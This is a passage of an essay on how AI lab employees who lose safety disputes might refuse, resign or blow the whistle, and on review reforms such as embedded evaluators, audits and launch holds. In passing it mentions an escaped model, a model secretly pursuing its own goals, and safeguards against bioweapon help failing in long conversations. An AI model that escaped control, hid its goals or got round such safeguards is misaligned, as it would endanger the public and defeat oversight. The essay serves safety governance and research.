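The public is in the neighbours' position. If an escaped model shut down a hospital, it would be absurd to tell the patients that the lab had followed its procedure and considered every employee's objection. Estlund thinks people can come under an authority they never agreed to if it would have been wrong to refuse. This might explain why everyone should accept the authority of a decent court, but it is hard to see why it would be wrong for a patient to refuse to let a private company decide how much risk of death they face.

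Health services and insurers face a related problem, because they can't pay for every treatment and patients disagree about which ones deserve the money. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions that would make such decisions fair to the people affected. The decision-maker must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Those reasons must be relevant to meeting people's varied needs with limited resources. People must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised. Finally, voluntary or public regulation must enforce the other three conditions.

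Labs meet these conditions only in part. They publish safety frameworks and model reports, but they can't publish details that would help attackers. A lab could still say how much risk it thinks it is imposing. Some of its reasons for imposing that risk would also be hard to defend to the public. Users might accept that a model's benefits outweigh a small risk, but a competitor's imminent launch gives bystanders no reason to accept it. Members of the public can't appeal against a release, and the laws that regulate labs still leave each safety judgement to the company.

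A patient who is refused an expensive drug belongs to a scheme that spends the money on other patients, and may benefit from it next year, but someone who never uses AI could die in an attack by a model and get nothing in return. Daniels and Sabin's conditions for health care decisions might therefore be too weak for catastrophic risks, because they require good reasons and a chance to appeal but give the people affected no control over the decision.

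Companies don't ask permission from everyone their products might hurt, and a lab could argue that it doesn't have to either. But carmakers have to meet safety standards set by governments, and voters can change the government. If a competent public authority set standards for powerful models, a lab that met them could claim that the public had some say. Until then, a lab's strongest claim is that it has tried to judge the risk well, which brings the argument back to how accurate its review is.

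None of this gives the dissenter the authority to decide either. Nobody elected the dissenter to speak for the public, and most people might prefer the launch. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether a vote on a risky action should include everyone it affects, and leave the question open. That the public has no say is a better reason for a dissenter to report a danger to someone who does represent the public than to decide the matter personally.

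### When may an employee disclose a danger, and when must they?

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known answer, which the Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes. He thought disclosure was permissible if the company was about to do serious harm to employees or the public, but only after the employee had reported the danger to their immediate supervisor and, if the supervisor did nothing effective, exhausted the other internal procedures. He thought disclosure became a duty only if the employee also had documents that would convince an impartial person and good reason to believe that going public would bring about the necessary change.

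These conditions suit a defective car better than a disputed AI model. An employee with a crash report can show an outsider what is wrong, but the evidence about a model may be ambiguous even to experts. Going through every internal procedure could also take months, while a company may launch within days. Neither OpenAI's policy nor California's SB 53 requires staff to complain internally before they go to the authorities. De George's requirement makes most sense where the internal route leads quickly to someone who can stop the launch.

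Theories like De George's treat whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes the standard theory as a duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little personal sacrifice. Michael Davis, a philosopher who studied engineering ethics, thought this did not fit the facts, because real whistleblowers often suffer greatly for speaking up, many expose wrongs that would not cause much physical harm, and they often fail to prevent anything.

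In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) tests theories of whistleblowing on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had argued against launching Challenger in January 1986, and he later testified to the commission investigating the explosion. His testimony came too late to save the seven astronauts. Davis thinks the duty to speak comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*). In his view, people who help an organisation do something seriously wrong must reveal it if staying silent would make them part of it.

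Defenders of the standard view reply that Davis misread it. De George, for instance, permits disclosure in many cases where he does not require it, so a whistleblower who suffers badly for disclosing may have done more than was morally required. The two approaches still disagree about several situations that could arise at a lab.

| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| The company hides an evaluator's alarming result from a regulator | The evaluator may disclose it if internal reports fail, and must if the evidence is convincing and disclosure is likely to help | The evaluator must disclose it, because their work now supports a deception |
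| Careful reviewers consider an ambiguous result and, in the evaluator's view, misjudge it | Disclosure may be permissible, but is probably not a duty | There is probably no duty, because an honest misjudgement is not serious wrongdoing |
| An employee on an unrelated team learns that the company has hidden a danger | The same as for the evaluator | There is no duty based on complicity, because the employee's work did not contribute |
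| An engineer knows why a disaster happened | There is a duty only if speaking could prevent further harm | The engineer must speak if silence would help to cover up the wrong |

De George's approach seems better for catastrophic risks that nobody has hidden. If thousands of people might die, it matters little whether the person who could warn them had any part in the work. But an evaluator whose name is on a misleading safety report has a reason to correct it even if nobody is likely to listen, and Davis's approach accounts for this reason, which a calculation of consequences can miss.

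### Refusing, resigning and disclosing

Dissenters who have lost an argument can refuse to work on the launch, leave the company or tell someone outside it. These actions affect different people, so a reason that justifies one may not justify another.

An engineer who refuses to work on a launch is mainly deciding whether to take part themselves. They don't need to show that the reviewers were wrong or that the launch should stop, and a 3.4 per cent risk of mass death seems enough to justify refusing. The company can usually give the work to someone else. But Estlund points out that if one jailer may refuse to carry out a sentence, so may every replacement, and then nobody has to carry it out. If only one person can do the work, their refusal amounts to a veto and needs a stronger justification.

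Secretly sabotaging a release is different from openly refusing to prepare it, because the company can respond to a refusal. An engineer who quietly breaks the release takes the decision away from everyone else without their knowledge. Sabotage also exposes the company to the unilateralist's curse, since one mistaken saboteur is enough to stop a good launch.

Resigning requires even less agreement about the facts. An employee may leave because they no longer trust the people in charge, without claiming that any particular decision was wrong. Leaving ends their future contribution, but it may not end their responsibility, because the model they helped to train keeps running. As Hirschman warned, it can also deprive the organisation of a critic it needs. Someone who resigns to avoid complicity should at least consider who will do the job next. But well-paid employees should also be suspicious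 of their reasons for believing that their presence makes a lab safer, because almost anyone in their position can find some.

Disclosure needs the most justification, because it imposes a decision on colleagues, the company and possibly the public. The quality of the review also matters more for disclosure than for any other action. If the reviewers examined the evidence, had the power to stop the launch and rarely miss dangers of this kind, a dissenter who goes to the press is probably making a mistake. The case for disclosure is much stronger if the evidence never reached the reviewers, or if executives misled them about it. An engineer who only wants to stop contributing can do so without first judging whether the review was sound.

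The dissenter also has to choose what to reveal and to whom. Telling a regulator that reviewers never saw an important test result reveals a flaw in the decision that the regulator can check. Posting the result online might also reveal how to make the model do something dangerous. Even if the public deserved a warning, publishing the method could still be wrong.

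## Which changes to safety review would give dissenters better reason to trust it?

A dissenter has good reason to defer to a review that rarely misses dangers, but whether they will accept losing depends more on whether they think someone took their objection seriously. A reform can make decisions more accurate without making dissenters more willing to accept a loss, or the reverse, so each proposal is judged on both. No AI lab has published a before-and-after comparison for any of these reforms, so the ratings in the table are rough judgements based mostly on evidence from elsewhere.

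| Proposal | More accurate decisions? | More willingness to accept a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Written dissent with a reasoned reply | Somewhat, if the reply comes before the launch | Somewhat |
| A decider independent of the launch schedule | Probably | Probably, except where the objection is moral |
| Appeal to the board | Only if directors have expert help | Somewhat |
| Internal audit | Somewhat, over many launches | Little |
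| Third-party compliance review | Somewhat, where the lab breaks its own rules | Somewhat, for staff who suspect a breach |
| Outside evaluators with staff-like access | Probably more than any other proposal | Only if staff can talk to them freely |
| Government whistleblower office | Somewhat, by making concealment riskier | It could reduce it |
| Published counts of concerns and outcomes | Little directly | It depends on what the counts show |

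### Written answers and independent deciders

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a dissent channel that has to settle disputes, rather than one that only tells leaders that a member of staff disagrees. The design copies the independent panel and right of appeal at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The paper concerns a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, but a private lab could borrow most of the design.

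A lab could also attach the dissent to the decision record and require the executive who approves a release to answer it point by point before signing. This improves accuracy only if the dissent contains something the executive didn't know or hadn't thought through. The evidence on acceptance is better but mixed, since good explanations helped rejected journal authors accept the decision, but even-handed court opinions did little to help people accept rulings they disliked.

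The main drawback may be legal risk. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that a review showing a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly could help prove negligence in court. A written dissent could do the same, so company lawyers may prefer staff to raise their worries in conversation.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a dissenter stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. More people would probably object if they could stay anonymous. But the panel could not easily question the person who ran the test, so it might understand the evidence less well.

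Who makes the decision matters more than how politely they reply to dissenters. The Columbia investigators wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs, and the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override its safety advisers. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the final say to a board of technical experts. At set points, such as before internal use, developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. NASA's decision to bring Starliner home without its crew is the best evidence that independent authorities, and placing the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, can change an outcome, although NASA had another spacecraft available.

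A decision-maker who is blamed for disasters but not for delays will tend to be too cautious. Independent reviewers can also know less about a model, because the people who understand it best usually helped to build it. Dissenters may not trust those people to judge it. A lab can reduce this problem by requiring the builders to supply the evidence and having someone else rule on it.

An appeal to the board may also make a dissenter feel better about losing without improving the decision, if directors can't judge the evidence. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are part-time, and Not For Private Gain says there are early warning signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight expected of it. Directors would therefore need their own technical staff, which is the main cost of this proposal.

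### Auditors and compliance reviews

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed that labs set up an internal audit team that reports to the board rather than management. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, and could also receive concerns from staff. Large companies in other industries commonly have such teams, but this is only weak evidence that one would catch a dangerous model. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. An audit team would also do little for someone who has just lost an argument, since auditors mostly improve a process over many decisions.

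Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside firm check whether a lab is following its own safety framework. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and some told reviewers about problems they had kept from upper management. Staff could read a lightly redacted version of the report under a confidentiality agreement, which would give a dissenter more evidence than an executive's assurance.

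The value of an outside review to dissenters depends on its terms. In the most thorough version, an accounting firm and technical experts review the lab every 12 months, and the lab delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the minimal version, the lab only acknowledges that a review took place and delays nothing, so dissenters would gain almost nothing from it.

Even a thorough compliance review does not assess whether the framework is good enough, so a lab that scrupulously applied a reckless threshold would pass. The reviewers may also be too generous because they want to keep the client, and vague commitments make it easy to conclude that the lab complied. A clean report could then reassure dissenters more than it should. The lab also has to pay the reviewing firm and spend staff time on interviews.

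### What OpenAI promised outside evaluators

Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a safety research group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside labs with the access of an employee, though it has an interest in the proposal because it hoped to do this work. There is some evidence that inside access helps evaluators find problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

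Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump described its commitments as "morally binding", so companies could ignore them without breaking the law.

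The evaluators and OpenAI wanted different terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its conditions in a letter on 18 September, summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that these principles would give labs time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

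On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the coalition's conditions with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI, so it has less reason than a paid reviewer to please the company.

| Subject | What the coalition asked for | What Transluce got |
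|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same access as an internal assessor | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Freedom to publish results | Control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| The board | Unhampered access | The right to take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted findings |

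Transluce's right to approach the committee is stronger than any right OpenAI's published policy guarantees its own employees. But Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its published terms do not let it delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

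For dissenters, the limits on Apollo's conversations with employees are probably the most important. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). These rules protect secrets and keep Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but they may also force an employee who thinks a manager hid a test result to let the company know before telling the assessors.

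OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, because by early December 2026 OpenAI had given outsiders valuable access to its training and tests, but not the access an employee has. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

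### A government office and a public record

Beri and Baker propose a government office to receive and investigate tips about AI companies. It would let people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and advise those unsure whether they had grounds to report. It might also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of any penalty, a range taken from American financial regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, which is the best evidence that this model can work.

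The model fits fraud better than a disputed launch, because a lab that obeys the law but misjudges a risk may face no penalty, and then there would be no reward. The office would still make it riskier for executives to hide a result from reviewers, which should improve decisions. It could also make dissenters less willing to accept a decision against them, because they could take the argument elsewhere. But some of those decisions should not be final, so this is no reason to reject the office. Its main cost would be hiring staff who can tell a serious warning about an AI model from a mistaken one, and labs pay such people very well.

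A lab could also publish how many objections it receives, how many change a release, how long replies take and how many objectors leave within a year. Staff now have to work this out for themselves. AIWI advises insiders who are thinking of reporting internally to look at court filings, press coverage and colleagues' experiences to see how the company treated others. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose their channels for reporting and responding to incidents, but they don't ask for these counts.

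Accurate counts could lower acceptance if they showed that objections rarely change a launch. Managers could also inflate the figures by making minor changes. Suppose a lab reports that 10 of 40 objections led to changes, but 9 of the 10 only changed the wording of a safety report. Only one objection in 40 would have changed a launch. An auditor would therefore need to classify the changes. A lab with few objections might also have to combine several years of counts so that colleagues could not identify who objected.

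### An objection three days before a launch

Suppose a lab plans to release a model at noon on Thursday. On Monday morning, an evaluator finds that the safeguards against helping with biological weapons failed in 6 of 40 long conversations. The official tests used only short conversations. This example, including its deadlines, is invented.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
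| Monday, noon | The evaluator | File the results, the harm they fear, and what evidence would change their mind |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | A duty officer from outside the product team | Put the launch on hold if the objection concerns severe harm and offers new evidence |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The head of the launch | Answer each point in writing |
| Wednesday, noon | An internal auditor, an outside assessor and an expert suggested by the evaluator | Order new tests and report on the results |
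| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | A safety officer whose pay does not depend on the launch | Decide, with reasons |
| Wednesday, 9 p.m. | The losing side | Appeal or accept the decision |
| Thursday, noon | The board's safety committee | Rule on any appeal, or extend the hold for up to a week |

The hold stops the launch, but engineers can keep preparing for it. If the company misses a deadline, the hold continues, so managers gain nothing by stalling. If the duty officer refuses to impose a hold, the evaluator can go straight to the safety officer.

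Suppose the panel orders 400 new conversations and the model gives dangerous help in 52 of them, or 13 per cent. The safety officer postpones the launch until engineers have fixed the safeguards. The head of the launch can appeal, but would have to explain to the committee why that failure rate is acceptable.

Suppose instead that biologists find that most of the original failures only repeated textbook material, and that 2 of the 400 new conversations gave real help. The head of the launch argues that this rate, 0.5 per cent, is very low. The evaluator replies that an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). The safety officer therefore approves the launch on the condition that the company suspends any account after ten suspicious attempts. If the monitoring catches every attempt, the limit cuts the chance of success to about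 5 per cent per account. The evaluator appeals, objecting that an attacker can open many accounts. The committee rejects the appeal and states in writing how much risk it is accepting.

The evaluator has lost, but the procedure exposed a flaw in their evidence and led to changes in the terms of the release. Nobody now disputes the test results, and the remaining disagreement is about how much risk the company may impose on the public.

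The evaluator may keep their dissent on the record, where the board and outside assessors can read it, and may move to other work without a penalty in their next appraisal. They can reopen the case with new evidence and can warn a regulator at any stage. They may not sabotage the launch or publish a method for bypassing the safeguards.

Three months later, the auditor compares each side's predictions with what happened, such as how many users got past the safeguards. Unlike disasters, these smaller failures happen often enough to show whether a review works. If the dissenters predict better than the deciders over many launches, the lab will know its review is too lenient. If the deciders predict better, future dissenters will have good reason to defer to them.

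### What the extra procedure would cost

Executives will object that rivals won't wait. In the example, an objection that fails doesn't delay the launch, because the hold runs during the three days that remained before it. An objection on Thursday morning would delay the launch by several days. A longer delay could also let a less careful company release its model first, and the public might then be no safer. Homewood and colleagues think that publishing compliance reviews could ease this pressure by showing each lab that its rivals were taking precautions, though nobody has tested this. The surest way to avoid late delays is to let assessors and dissenters challenge the evidence during training, so that fewer objections arrive in launch week.

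Speed also makes the panel less reliable. Two days is enough to rerun a test of safeguards, but not to work out whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. To investigate that, the committee would have to extend the hold, and the lab would have to accept a significant delay.

More reviewers also mean more people who could leak something. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how risky safety reviewers would be. A lab can log which files an assessor opens and make them read the most sensitive ones in a secure room. Logging who talks to the assessor would also protect secrets, but it would discourage the conversations that make outside review worth having. As a compromise, the internal auditor could hold those logs and release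 them only for a leak investigation.

A staff member who opposes every launch could file objections just to cause delay. In the launch example, the requirement for new evidence prevents the same objection from stopping a release twice. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a stronger power, under which any employee could immediately halt a training run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop production. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, to limit sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause, which would be harder to abuse but slower in an emergency. Managers could also manipulate the process by announcing a launch date at the last moment or classifying every objection as minor, so the auditor should check those decisions too.

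The hardest argument to answer is that rules can't fix a careless culture. David Robinson made roughly this point when he left OpenAI, and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported bad appraisals after using a formal right to object. At an AI lab, a launch may also raise the value of everyone's shares, which gives staff a reason to resent a colleague who delays it. Rules can still help, because an automatic hold works even when an executive doesn't want to read the objection. But someone has to file that objection first. If managers punish the first person who does, the lab may never receive another, and people reading its records could mistake the lack of objections for satisfaction with the review process.
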